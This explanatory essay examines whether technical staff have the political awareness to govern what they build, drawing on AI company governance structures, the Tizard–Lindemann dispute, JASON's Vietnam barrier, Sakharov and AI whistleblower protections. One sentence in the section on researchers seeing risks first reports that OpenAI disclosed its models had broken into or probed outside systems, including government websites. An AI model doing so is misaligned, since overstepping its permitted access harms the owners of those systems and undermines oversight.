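# Do scientists and engineers have the political awareness to govern the technologies they build?

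## What it means to govern a technology, and what political awareness is

The scientists, engineers and researchers who build a powerful technology, its technical staff, often try to influence how other people use it, and politicians, officers, executives or investors often overrule them. This raises the question of whether technical staff understand politics well enough to steer the technology. It also raises the question of whether they have the right to, since being good at politics doesn't entitle anyone to decide for everyone else. Artificial intelligence has made both questions pressing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who could refuse when the company's commercial interests conflict with its stated mission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share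 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A handful of frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable models, now make decisions with consequences on that scale, and most of the people who understand the models best work for them.

### Authority, power and leverage

To govern a technology is to make decisions that other people follow, such as whether to build it, who may use it and when to stop. Formal authority is the right to make such a decision, and it comes from a law, a charter or a contract. Effective power is the ability to get the decision carried out. People confuse the two because the same people usually have both, but that can change quickly. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November 2023. Four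 days later, after heavy pressure from investors and a revolt by staff, who had no vote in the decision, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

Less dramatic versions of the same gap appear elsewhere. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve senior decision makers in government, business, universities and civil society, asking how they could change their institutions, from formal regulation down to personal contacts. One respondent, a senator, reported having little influence over the people he worked with, although his office carries about as much formal authority as any. Senior people tended to feel more powerful inside their institutions, yet some with much less power reported a similar sense of being able to act. Twelve people's accounts of their own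 influence can't measure much, and people may feel more or less powerful than they are.

A group without authority may have leverage if it can make others change course by withholding its labour, knowledge or public support. AI researchers have more leverage than most employees because few people can do their work.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses open to people who dislike where an organisation is heading. They can object, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most, and would have complained loudest, tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad after its unhappiest customers moved their goods to lorries, because the state covered its losses and the customers best able to complain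 had gone. Loyalty, in his account, keeps people in place long enough to try voice.

Ben Mann's career in AI includes both exit and voice. He was one of the developers of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in 2021 he joined the colleagues who were leaving to start Anthropic. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), he signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government in July 2026. The letter counts as voice even though it was addressed to the government rather than his employer, because Hirschman's definition includes appeals to a higher authority.

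### Four parts of political awareness

Political awareness, as the term is used here, covers four abilities, and a person can have any of them without the rest.

The ability closest to technical work is foreseeing a technology's social effects. An engineer who builds face recognition for unlocking phones has this ability if she realises that police forces will want to use it on crowds. Another is seeing who makes a decision and what they want. A researcher who hopes to delay a product launch may discover that the date is set in a contract with a large customer, so the head of sales, rather than the head of research, can change it. A third is building support in time. Persuading two directors and that customer before the board meets would help the researcher far more than a petition with a thousand names the following week.

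The final ability is designing rules that last. Anthropic tried to do this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023 as a new outside body with the right to elect some of the company's directors. The Trust's designers wanted to be able to fix mistakes without letting anyone abolish the Trust when it became inconvenient. Anthropic explained that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but the required majorities would rise as the Trust's power grew.

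A scientific education plausibly helps with foresight, but it's much less obvious why it would help with the other three, which look more like the skills of a lobbyist, a campaign manager and a constitutional lawyer. Anyone who claims technical people lack political awareness therefore needs to say which part they lack.

### When a defeat shows naivety

When technical staff lose a dispute over a technology, the defeat alone is little evidence of how politically skilled they were, because either of two explanations could account for it. On the naivety explanation, they lost because they misread the politics, and a shrewder group would have done better with the same means. On the structural explanation, they lost because money, competition or the state held the power, and shrewdness would have changed little.

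In the cases in later sections, a defeat shows naivety only if a better-informed group with the same resources would probably have won.

In that sentence, "better-informed" means knowing what somebody could have found out at the time, not what historians learned later. "The same resources" means the same number of people, money, formal authority and leverage, including leverage the group failed to notice. The allies may differ, because winning allies is a large part of what political awareness is for. "Probably" rules out long shots. If good judgement would have raised the chance of success from one in twenty to one in five, the group used poor judgement but would most likely have lost anyway.

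In a hypothetical case, twelve engineers at a firm that makes crop-surveying drones learn that management plans to sell the border police a version that tracks people. They write a long, heartfelt letter to the chief technology officer, who agrees with all of it but has no vote on the sale. The board approves the sale three weeks later.

This looks like naivety, and it might be. Suppose the board split four to three, and one of the four came from a farmers' cooperative that bought most of the firm's drones. The cooperative's members would have hated the plan, but nobody told them about it. The firm's website listed its directors. If the group had read that list, it would have spent the three weeks talking to farmers, and the vote would probably have gone the other way, so naivety would explain the outcome.

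Suppose instead that the firm had six weeks of cash left and no other orders in sight, and that its lender could seize the business if the directors turned this order down. The directors voted seven to nil to accept it. The engineers were just as naive as before and wrote the same letter to the same wrong person, but their naivety didn't cause their defeat, because even the best lobbyist in the country would have lost.

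The second version of the test has to be applied separately to each thing a group wanted, because the answers can differ. A shrewder group could not have stopped the sale, but it might have won a contract clause barring the police from keeping the footage. The test also depends on evidence about the people who decided (their votes, their alternatives, what they conceded to others), which is harder to find than evidence that a letter was clumsy. Successes need the same scrutiny, since a group can succeed by accident.

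### Who holds formal authority at three AI companies

OpenAI runs its business through a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate form and the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions from the company. On safety and security questions, the directors must put the mission ahead of profit. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company considers it safe. At the time of the agreement, a researcher chaired the committee, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. But Kolter came from outside the company, and OpenAI's own researchers, many of whom hold shares, appoint no directors. The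 terms may also change. One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure hinder a stock-market listing at a good price.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a more intricate division of votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and a general vote of shareholders elects the other three. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of that general vote, and public shareholders split the rest. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the public's, and the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg.

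Five of those seven founders made their names in technical AI research, so in one sense researchers hold a great deal of authority at Anthropic, but they hold it as founders. Mann has worked there since the company began in January 2021, and Anthropic still calls him a co-founder, but Dina reports that he is not a member of the founders' company and has no say over the controlling share. The charter assigns authority without regard to technical work.

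AI researchers have a smaller place in the bodies that are supposed to check the founders. The Trust's first five members, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. By October 2026 the members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, with one seat empty. Stubbs is the first physicist to join, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, noted, and uses AI tools in research every day, but doesn't build them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes through the company's filing at length).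 The board's safety and risk committee fits the same description. In late October it consisted of Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The Trust's reach also has limits, since trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It is hard to tell from outside whether they could hold out against determined opposition. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) complained that the Trust's governing agreement was still not public in early October 2026 and urged the company to publish it.

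Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for an unusual class of shares that goes only to employees other than the co-founders, carries no claim on profits, and votes "only on certain limited matters". As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, employees have some real formal authority, but they can use it against the Trust only when the founders agree. This authority belongs to employees in general, so an accountant holds it on the same terms as a researcher.

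This is still more than most technology workers have. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* observes that staff shares usually bring money but no formal say in decisions. But when the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees shares with ten times the votes of common stock.

Google DeepMind has the most conventional structure of the three. It is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so final authority lies with Alphabet's board and the shareholders who elect it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. No outside trust or foundation appoints directors to serve a mission. In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal bodies, a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. (AGI is artificial general intelligence,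 roughly AI that can match people in all areas.) Researchers are prominent in these bodies, but their authority comes from the company's management, which can take it back.

These charts don't establish who has effective power. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares have no vote on general matters. Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, also have contracts that govern when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The legal duty to the public is also untested. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit starts to cost money.

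### Four views

People who look at this history tend to hold one of four views. The first is that technical people are politically naive and lose because they misjudge how decisions get made. The second is that those who build a technology understand it best and should have more say over it than they do now. The third, in the tradition of the political theorist Robert Dahl, is that elected institutions should decide, however able the experts are. Dahl called the alternative, rule by those with supposedly superior knowledge, "guardianship". The fourth is that money and competition decide what happens regardless of anyone's skill, which makes the argument about experts irrelevant.

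The four claims address two different questions. The claims about naivety and money are competing explanations of why technical staff lose, while those about builders and elected institutions are competing views on who ought to win. A person could consistently believe that AI researchers are hopeless at politics and that they deserve more authority, perhaps because they will never get it through political manoeuvring.

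## The view that technical people are politically naive

People who hold this view usually grant that scientists and engineers are clever, but argue that the cleverness doesn't transfer to politics. A technical education consists largely of problems whose answers somebody can check, for example by running a program. A person who gets many of these right learns to trust their own reasoning, and brings that confidence to political problems. Those depend on what other people want and when they will act, and the feedback is too slow and unclear to correct misplaced confidence. A physicist who misjudges a minister may never find out, because the minister will be polite to her anyway.

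Shyam Sankar makes a recent version of this argument in *Building Is Not Geopolitics*, an essay republished by Pirate Wires. The Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence* describes him as a US Army colonel and an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the military. Sankar borrows the phrase "jagged intelligence", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined to describe how AI systems are smart about some things and dumb about others. He thinks people are jagged too, and technologists more than most. "Too many assume that technical genius confers a special political wisdom," he writes, and the idealism that helps them build new things also "bleeds into naiveté". He argues that AI researchers who try to restrict how the US government uses their models are repeating the errors of the nuclear debates, when, he says, smart people championed policies that weakened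 America and abandoned millions behind the Iron Curtain. He thinks restrictions today would give the Chinese Communist Party an advantage.

Much of this is a disagreement about policy. The researchers are wrong if restrictions help China more than they protect anyone. But career politicians disagree about China too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand politics. Sankar also shifts from whether builders are able to govern their technology to whether they have the right to, when he objects that they think their work "qualifies them to control how our society deploys it". He has an interest in the outcome too, since the restrictions would apply to Palantir's customers.

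The record is mixed on whether technical people are overconfident in their political judgment. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, badly misjudged how the staff would react to Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. But the four physicists on the Scientific Panel of 1945, which advised on the use of the atomic bomb, explicitly said they had no special competence in politics.

### Tizard, Lindemann and closed politics

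The classic account of scientists fighting over policy is *Science and Government*, the 1960 Harvard lectures by C. P. Snow, a physicist who became a novelist and recruited scientists for the government. According to Time, Snow worried that even in a democracy a "handful of men in secret" make the choices that decide whether people live or die. He focused on Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, who became friends as science students in Germany and ended as enemies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960), Tizard joined the civil service and in 1934 took charge of a committee on Britain's air defence. Lindemann rose through society and Parliament as the friend and adviser of Winston Churchill, who was then out of office.

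Snow called Tizard's world "closed politics", meaning politics in which nobody can appeal to a larger body, such as a parliament or an electorate. People get their way by persuading a committee, working through a hierarchy, or influencing one powerful man. Snow called the last of these court politics.

Tizard's committee backed radar in 1935, when the technique was barely proven. Lindemann joined the committee that year and wanted priority for other devices, including bombs to drop on enemy aircraft. Two members, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, eventually resigned in protest. Snow called this "a standard English committee maneuver", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). The air minister then set up the committee again without Lindemann, and Tizard got his radar stations. The Spectator's review of Snow's published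 lectures, *Salesmen in Power* (1961), describes Lindemann as "outnumbered and overruled".

The dispute between Tizard and Lindemann counts against the view that technical people are politically naive. Tizard and his allies knew who made the decision and forced him to choose between them and Lindemann while the choice could still affect the air defences. Snow thought they had only narrowly succeeded. He argued that if Churchill had taken office in the mid-1930s, Lindemann would have run the committee, the radar project would have stopped and Britain would have lost the air battle of 1940. That is a guess, and Snow plainly preferred Tizard. The physicist R. V. Jones, who had studied under Lindemann, later disputed that Lindemann had been hostile to radar.

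Churchill became prime minister in 1940 and brought Lindemann into government. Tizard lost his position, and the government sent him on a mission to the United States, which he suspected was meant to get him out of the way. In March 1942 Lindemann gave the cabinet a paper on bombing Germany. By Snow's account, it argued that concentrated bombing of working-class housing could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within about eighteen months. Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. The government sided with Lindemann. The Harvard Crimson reported that Snow told his audience a bombing survey had checked the estimates after the war. In the published lectures, he wrote that Lindemann's estimate was off by a factor of ten.

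So Lindemann, the scientist with the most political skill in the story, at least of the courtly kind, was badly wrong on the question that mattered most. He lacked foresight, and he also got a number wrong, in exactly the sort of problem where a technical education is supposed to help. Snow diagnosed a weakness for devices, a "euphoria of gadgets" in the phrase quoted in Naughton's *The culture crosser*. That is about as close as he came to Sankar's complaint. But his remedy was to put more scientists into government, so that ministers would rely less on hunches, and never again to have one scientist advise a leader whom no other scientist could reach.

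Tizard would probably have lost in 1942 even if he had been politically shrewder. He knew well whom Churchill listened to, but he could reach Churchill only through Lindemann, and closed politics gave him no outside audience. The policy was also already under way. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on the morale of German civilians in February, six weeks before Lindemann's paper, and bombers were nearly the only means Britain had of striking Germany directly.

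Lindemann was unusually close to a prime minister, but his skill at advancing himself may not have been unusual. Matias's *Strange Stability* reviews a 2026 book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson. Wilson portrays American Cold War scientists as gaining money and influence by advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons makers in private. One of his examples is a *Scientific American* article that made the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin famous as critics of a weapon. Wilson says that they submitted a draft supporting the weapon, that the magazine's editors steered them toward opposing it, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. If he is right, these scientists were not politically naive.

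### The JASON barrier

Garwin also belonged to JASON, a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, who spent part of each summer advising the Pentagon. JASON's best-known failure looks much more naive than anything Tizard did.

The idea came from a lawyer, Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School, who in January 1966 proposed a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos. Fisher reasoned that if the barrier stopped North Vietnam from sending men and supplies south, the United States could stop bombing the North (Correll, *Igloo White*). According to an official Air Force history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific thought the plan a waste of troops, but the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, liked it enough to give the Army research money.

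That spring four eminent academics from Harvard and MIT offered McNamara a summer study. One of them, the economist Carl Kaysen, remembered its purpose as "finding more effective ways than bombing". But in his reply McNamara asked about night-vision devices, defoliation and "area-denial weapons", according to a passage from Ann Finkbeiner's history *The Jasons* (2006) quoted by bfeldman68 (2008), a blog hostile to the group.

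Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who worked with JASON that summer, recalled that he and five members devised the basic scheme in one afternoon at a girls' school in Massachusetts (Deitchman, in *An Insider’s Account*, wrote nearly forty years later and warned that his memory might be off). The finished study, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, sets out how the system would work:

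- Aircraft would scatter small "Gravel" mines over a belt of mountainous jungle to close off unused trails, along with aspirin-sized "button bomblets" that made a loud noise underfoot.
- Microphones dropped by parachute would pick up the explosions, and the engines of trucks on the roads, and radio the sounds to patrol aircraft overhead.
- The patrol aircraft would call in strikes with cluster bombs, intended to kill about 30% of whatever group the sensors had found.

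Men who wanted less violence had designed a very violent system, which would use 20 million Gravel mines a month, 10,000 cluster weapons and 1,600 sensors, at about $800 million a year. In the study, the mines were meant to stop people and the bomblets were the harmless noisemakers, although Nalty describes the mines that way.

The study was realistic about the barrier's limits. It warned that the North Vietnamese might learn to cope with the first version within months, since "we are pitting a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings". It listed ways round the barrier, by sea or through Cambodia, and noted that success might spread the war further into Laos. On page 28, in a passage about engineering, it said that the barrier would not necessarily replace current efforts against infiltration and "would most likely be added to them".

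A companion report argued that bombing North Vietnam was having no real effect on the war in the South. The barrier study's four recommendations covered intelligence, a task force and faster development of mines and sensors, but none made the barrier conditional on ending the bombing. McNamara could therefore adopt the barrier and ignore the argument against bombing.

Deitchman remembered that John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, was unhappy to hear at his briefing that the data were too poor to show whether the American strategy was working. McNaughton seemed to conclude that the study had failed because it hadn't proved he had a winning strategy. McNamara, who had already read the report, declined the briefing and asked mostly about the barrier. The scientists told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success, and he decided to risk it.

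McNamara put a general in charge, and several JASON members, including Garwin, joined the project's advisory committee (Finkbeiner, quoted in bfeldman68 (2008), *Columbia University's IDA Jason Project 1960s Work*). In 1967 troops began building a line of manned strongpoints south of the border between the two Vietnams, but North Vietnamese artillery stopped the work early the next year. The electronic part in Laos went into service. Sensors there sent data through relay aircraft to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts picked out targets. In tests in December 1967, the sensors located truck convoys well enough for aircraft to hit them. The test against soldiers on foot had barely started when commanders needed the sensors to defend the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh.

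The bombing of the North continued regardless. In October 1966 McNamara drafted advice to President Johnson to hold it at its existing level and possibly reduce it later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more bombing and called it one of the president's trump cards. Johnson left it essentially unchanged and went ahead with the barrier as well. He cut the bombing back in March 1968 and ended it that November, after the Tet offensive had shaken public support for the war and his advisers had turned towards negotiation. By then aircraft were concentrating on Laos, where they used the sensors to find targets. Nalty judged that seven campaigns there, lasting until 1972, only inconvenienced the enemy. American bombers also returned to the North in force in 1972. In a review of Finkbeiner's *The Jasons*, the physicist and JASON member Wolfgang Panofsky (2006) wrote that the group had meant to reduce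 the violence, but the Air Force used the instruments to assist the bombing instead. Students and colleagues protested against JASON members on their campuses, sometimes viciously.

The advisers' foresight was good, even on the point that hurt them, but they did not see clearly who made the decisions. They had won over McNamara, who already agreed with them about the bombing but could not end it. They also left no rule for how to use the barrier, though as outside consultants they had no authority to impose one.

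Better-connected professors would probably also have failed to get the bombing reduced. The Joint Chiefs, the Pacific commander and, by August 1967, a Senate subcommittee all wanted heavier attacks, and even the secretary of defense couldn't talk the president into a reduction. Naivety does more to explain why the professors took part than why the bombing continued. Their expertise gave them leverage, and they gave it up in exchange for a hope. Withholding it might not have stopped the project, since McNamara had already decided to test the idea when their reports arrived, but they would not have designed a weapon for a war they wanted to wind down.

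That same summer, a few JASON members studied whether to use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that doing so could hurt the United States more than its enemies. Deitchman had often heard loose talk of "a few nukes" around the Pentagon, and after the report he heard none. He inferred that the study had worked, though the Joint Chiefs considered nuclear options again during the 1968 siege of Khe Sanh. These advisers were no more worldly than the ones who designed the barrier, but they had the easier task of arguing against something that McNamara, as far as Deitchman could tell, did not want to do.

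### Sakharov and the marshal

On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a new type of hydrogen bomb that Andrei Sakharov had helped to design. A layer of warm air bent the shock wave back towards the ground, where it killed a young soldier and a two-year-old girl. At the banquet that night Sakharov toasted the hope that the bombs would always explode over test sites "and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with a dirty joke about an old man who prays before an icon for God to harden him and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, because she can do the guiding.

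Sakharov took Nedelin to mean that the designers would have no say over how anyone used the weapon. "Of course, I knew this already — I wasn't that naive," he wrote in his memoirs, which *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes at length. The exchange with Nedelin made him feel it too. The toast therefore shows no gap in his political awareness, and he wasn't trying to win anything with it.

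He did try in July 1961, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of nuclear scientists that the country would resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would help the Americans improve their weapons and damage the disarmament talks. Khrushchev shouted at him over dinner for half an hour. "You can be a good scientist without understanding a thing about politics," he said, and "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists" (the exchange appears in sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, which draws on the memoirs). Khrushchev was making Sankar's argument, but it doesn't fit Sakharov, whose note contained a sensible political judgement. He lacked support. He objected alone, after the decision had been made, and most of his colleagues didn't share his horror of testing.

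In September 1962 Sakharov tried to cancel one of two nearly identical nuclear tests. He made his rival a fairly sophisticated offer, to give up his own laboratory's device, and when that failed he telephoned Khrushchev. The minister in charge held the second test several hours early so that Sakharov couldn't interfere. Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept.

The following spring a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had been stuck for years over how to detect underground explosions, and his proposal avoided that problem. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar, but Khrushchev had turned it down. Sakharov used his rank and contacts to get Adamsky's idea to the leadership quickly. Khrushchev put it to the Americans on 2 July 1963, and the two countries signed a treaty with Britain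 on 5 August. Sakharov was proud of his part, and he had helped choose a good proposal and a good moment. But he had held the same rank and had the same access to Khrushchev in 1961. Since then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the Soviet and American governments, and Khrushchev now wanted a treaty.

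## The view that those who build a technology should have more say over it

Khrushchev could shout Sakharov down in 1961 because nothing obliged the Soviet leadership to consult the people who designed its bombs. Some people think arrangements like that are a mistake, and that those who build a powerful technology should have a real part in decisions about it. For AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

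1. Researchers see the risks first, because they run the tests and read the results.
2. Outsiders can't check what a company doesn't show them.
3. Top researchers are scarce, so companies have to bargain with them.
4. Researchers who are bad at politics can get better at it.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, calls AI researchers "society's first line of defense and its last". A technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were getting $5 million or more a year. The author concedes that any one employee may be unable to stop a release, since executives control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. The essay therefore proposes that researchers organise and ask for formal powers together.

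An investor has an interest in this view, because the essay praises researchers who leave to start new companies, which investors fund. The essay also says that AI executives privately agree about how powerful their staff are, and readers have only the author's word for that. But investors don't usually campaign for staff representatives on boards, so self-interest can't explain the whole argument.

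The claim that researchers see risks first is fairly strong for some risks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned about weak oversight of model testing, and that executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites. But researchers have no such advantage in seeing how a model affects schools or the job market, where a teacher or a payroll clerk may notice trouble sooner.

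Secrecy is a good reason for someone other than management to see the evidence, but that person need not be an employee. If companies had to show regulators everything their researchers see, this part of the argument would mostly no longer apply. The scarcity of researchers helps explain how they could get more say, but it doesn't show that they should have it. Air traffic controllers are also hard to replace, and few people conclude from this that they should set aviation policy.

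### What gave AI researchers leverage before 2020

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) looked at campaigns between 2013 and 2019 by people who worked on AI or studied its effects, and tried to explain why some succeeded.

Several of the campaigns concerned weapons. After the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed a letter on the subject. The campaigners didn't get a ban, but some of them spoke privately with diplomats and learned to anticipate what each national delegation would want, which is decent evidence that technical people can learn politics. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work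 on autonomous weapons.

Other campaigns took place inside companies. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google said in June that it would not renew the contract. In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Campaigns against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies achieved less. While fighting Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, two anonymous employees complained that opposing one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

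Belfield attributed the successes to two kinds of leverage. As experts, AI researchers had access to governments and companies that were new to the subject, and they presented a fairly united position early. As employees, they were hard to replace, and a company like Google, unlike a defence contractor, depends on the goodwill of ordinary users. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power". A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield thought the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements weakened the researchers' position.

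Belfield chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such campaigns succeed. They also mix employees with academics and campaigners, who had expertise but no labour to withhold from the company concerned.

Some of Belfield's expectations have held up well. Secrecy agreements continued to silence employees at OpenAI and elsewhere. Belfield also thought the subject might become more partisan, and Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump was blaming the "Radical Left" for public worry about AI risk. Belfield left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand. The pay reported in the Brookings essay suggests that top researchers were still in short supply in 2025. Belfield was also unsure whether researchers would stay united about military work, and described the break between the Pentagon and technology companies as temporary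 and only "perhaps" a lasting complication. That caution was wise, since Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

Belfield considered only human replacements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that happens, researchers could lose their bargaining power just as the decisions become most important. Researchers who want formal authority therefore have a reason to ask for it soon.

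### The right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

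- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

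The distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information was important here. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, defines trade secrets as technical knowledge that a competitor could use to copy a system. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions. The signatories also accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. These concessions were shrewd because they left companies with fewer respectable reasons to refuse.

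The letter's signatories described employees as among the few people who could hold AI companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight", and they doubted that special corporate structures would be enough. They did not ask for a vote or a veto, and the role they described for employees was partly a stopgap until effective government oversight exists.

California enacted some of the letter's requests in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or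 injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while training models may not qualify. It also doesn't protect people who go to the press. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

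Federal protections specifically for AI workers were still proposals in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A Senate draft from the same month would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which could put SB 53's protections at risk.

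### Formal roles for researchers

A protected channel to a regulator lets an engineer report a serious problem and keep her job, without first persuading her colleagues or the board. The outcome then depends on whether the regulator has the authority and staff to act on the report.

A staff seat on the board would give researchers a vote on the biggest decisions, including who runs the company, and access to the papers directors receive. According to a Brookings article, employees could press for an elected representative or for a works council, a staff body that advises executives. The other directors could outvote one representative, but they would have to hear the objection before deciding. OpenAI's board already had a researcher on it in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, who misread how the staff would respond to Altman's dismissal. A director elected by the staff might have judged their response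 better, but directors usually have to keep such plans secret, so the representative couldn't have asked colleagues what they thought.

A safety committee with a veto has a narrower job and more power within it. OpenAI's committee had very little power when it began in May 2024. It was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its leaders (OpenAI (2024)). Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he had left the committee by September. The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general confirmed the committee's veto and gave Kolter, its chair, the right to attend the company's board meetings and see what the board learns about AI safety decisions, although he has no seat on that board (Fortune (2025)).

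Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both OpenAI and the foundation, its nonprofit, but the foundation's announcement says he joined only the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer at the company. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, and the announcement says he will take no part there in any model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation.

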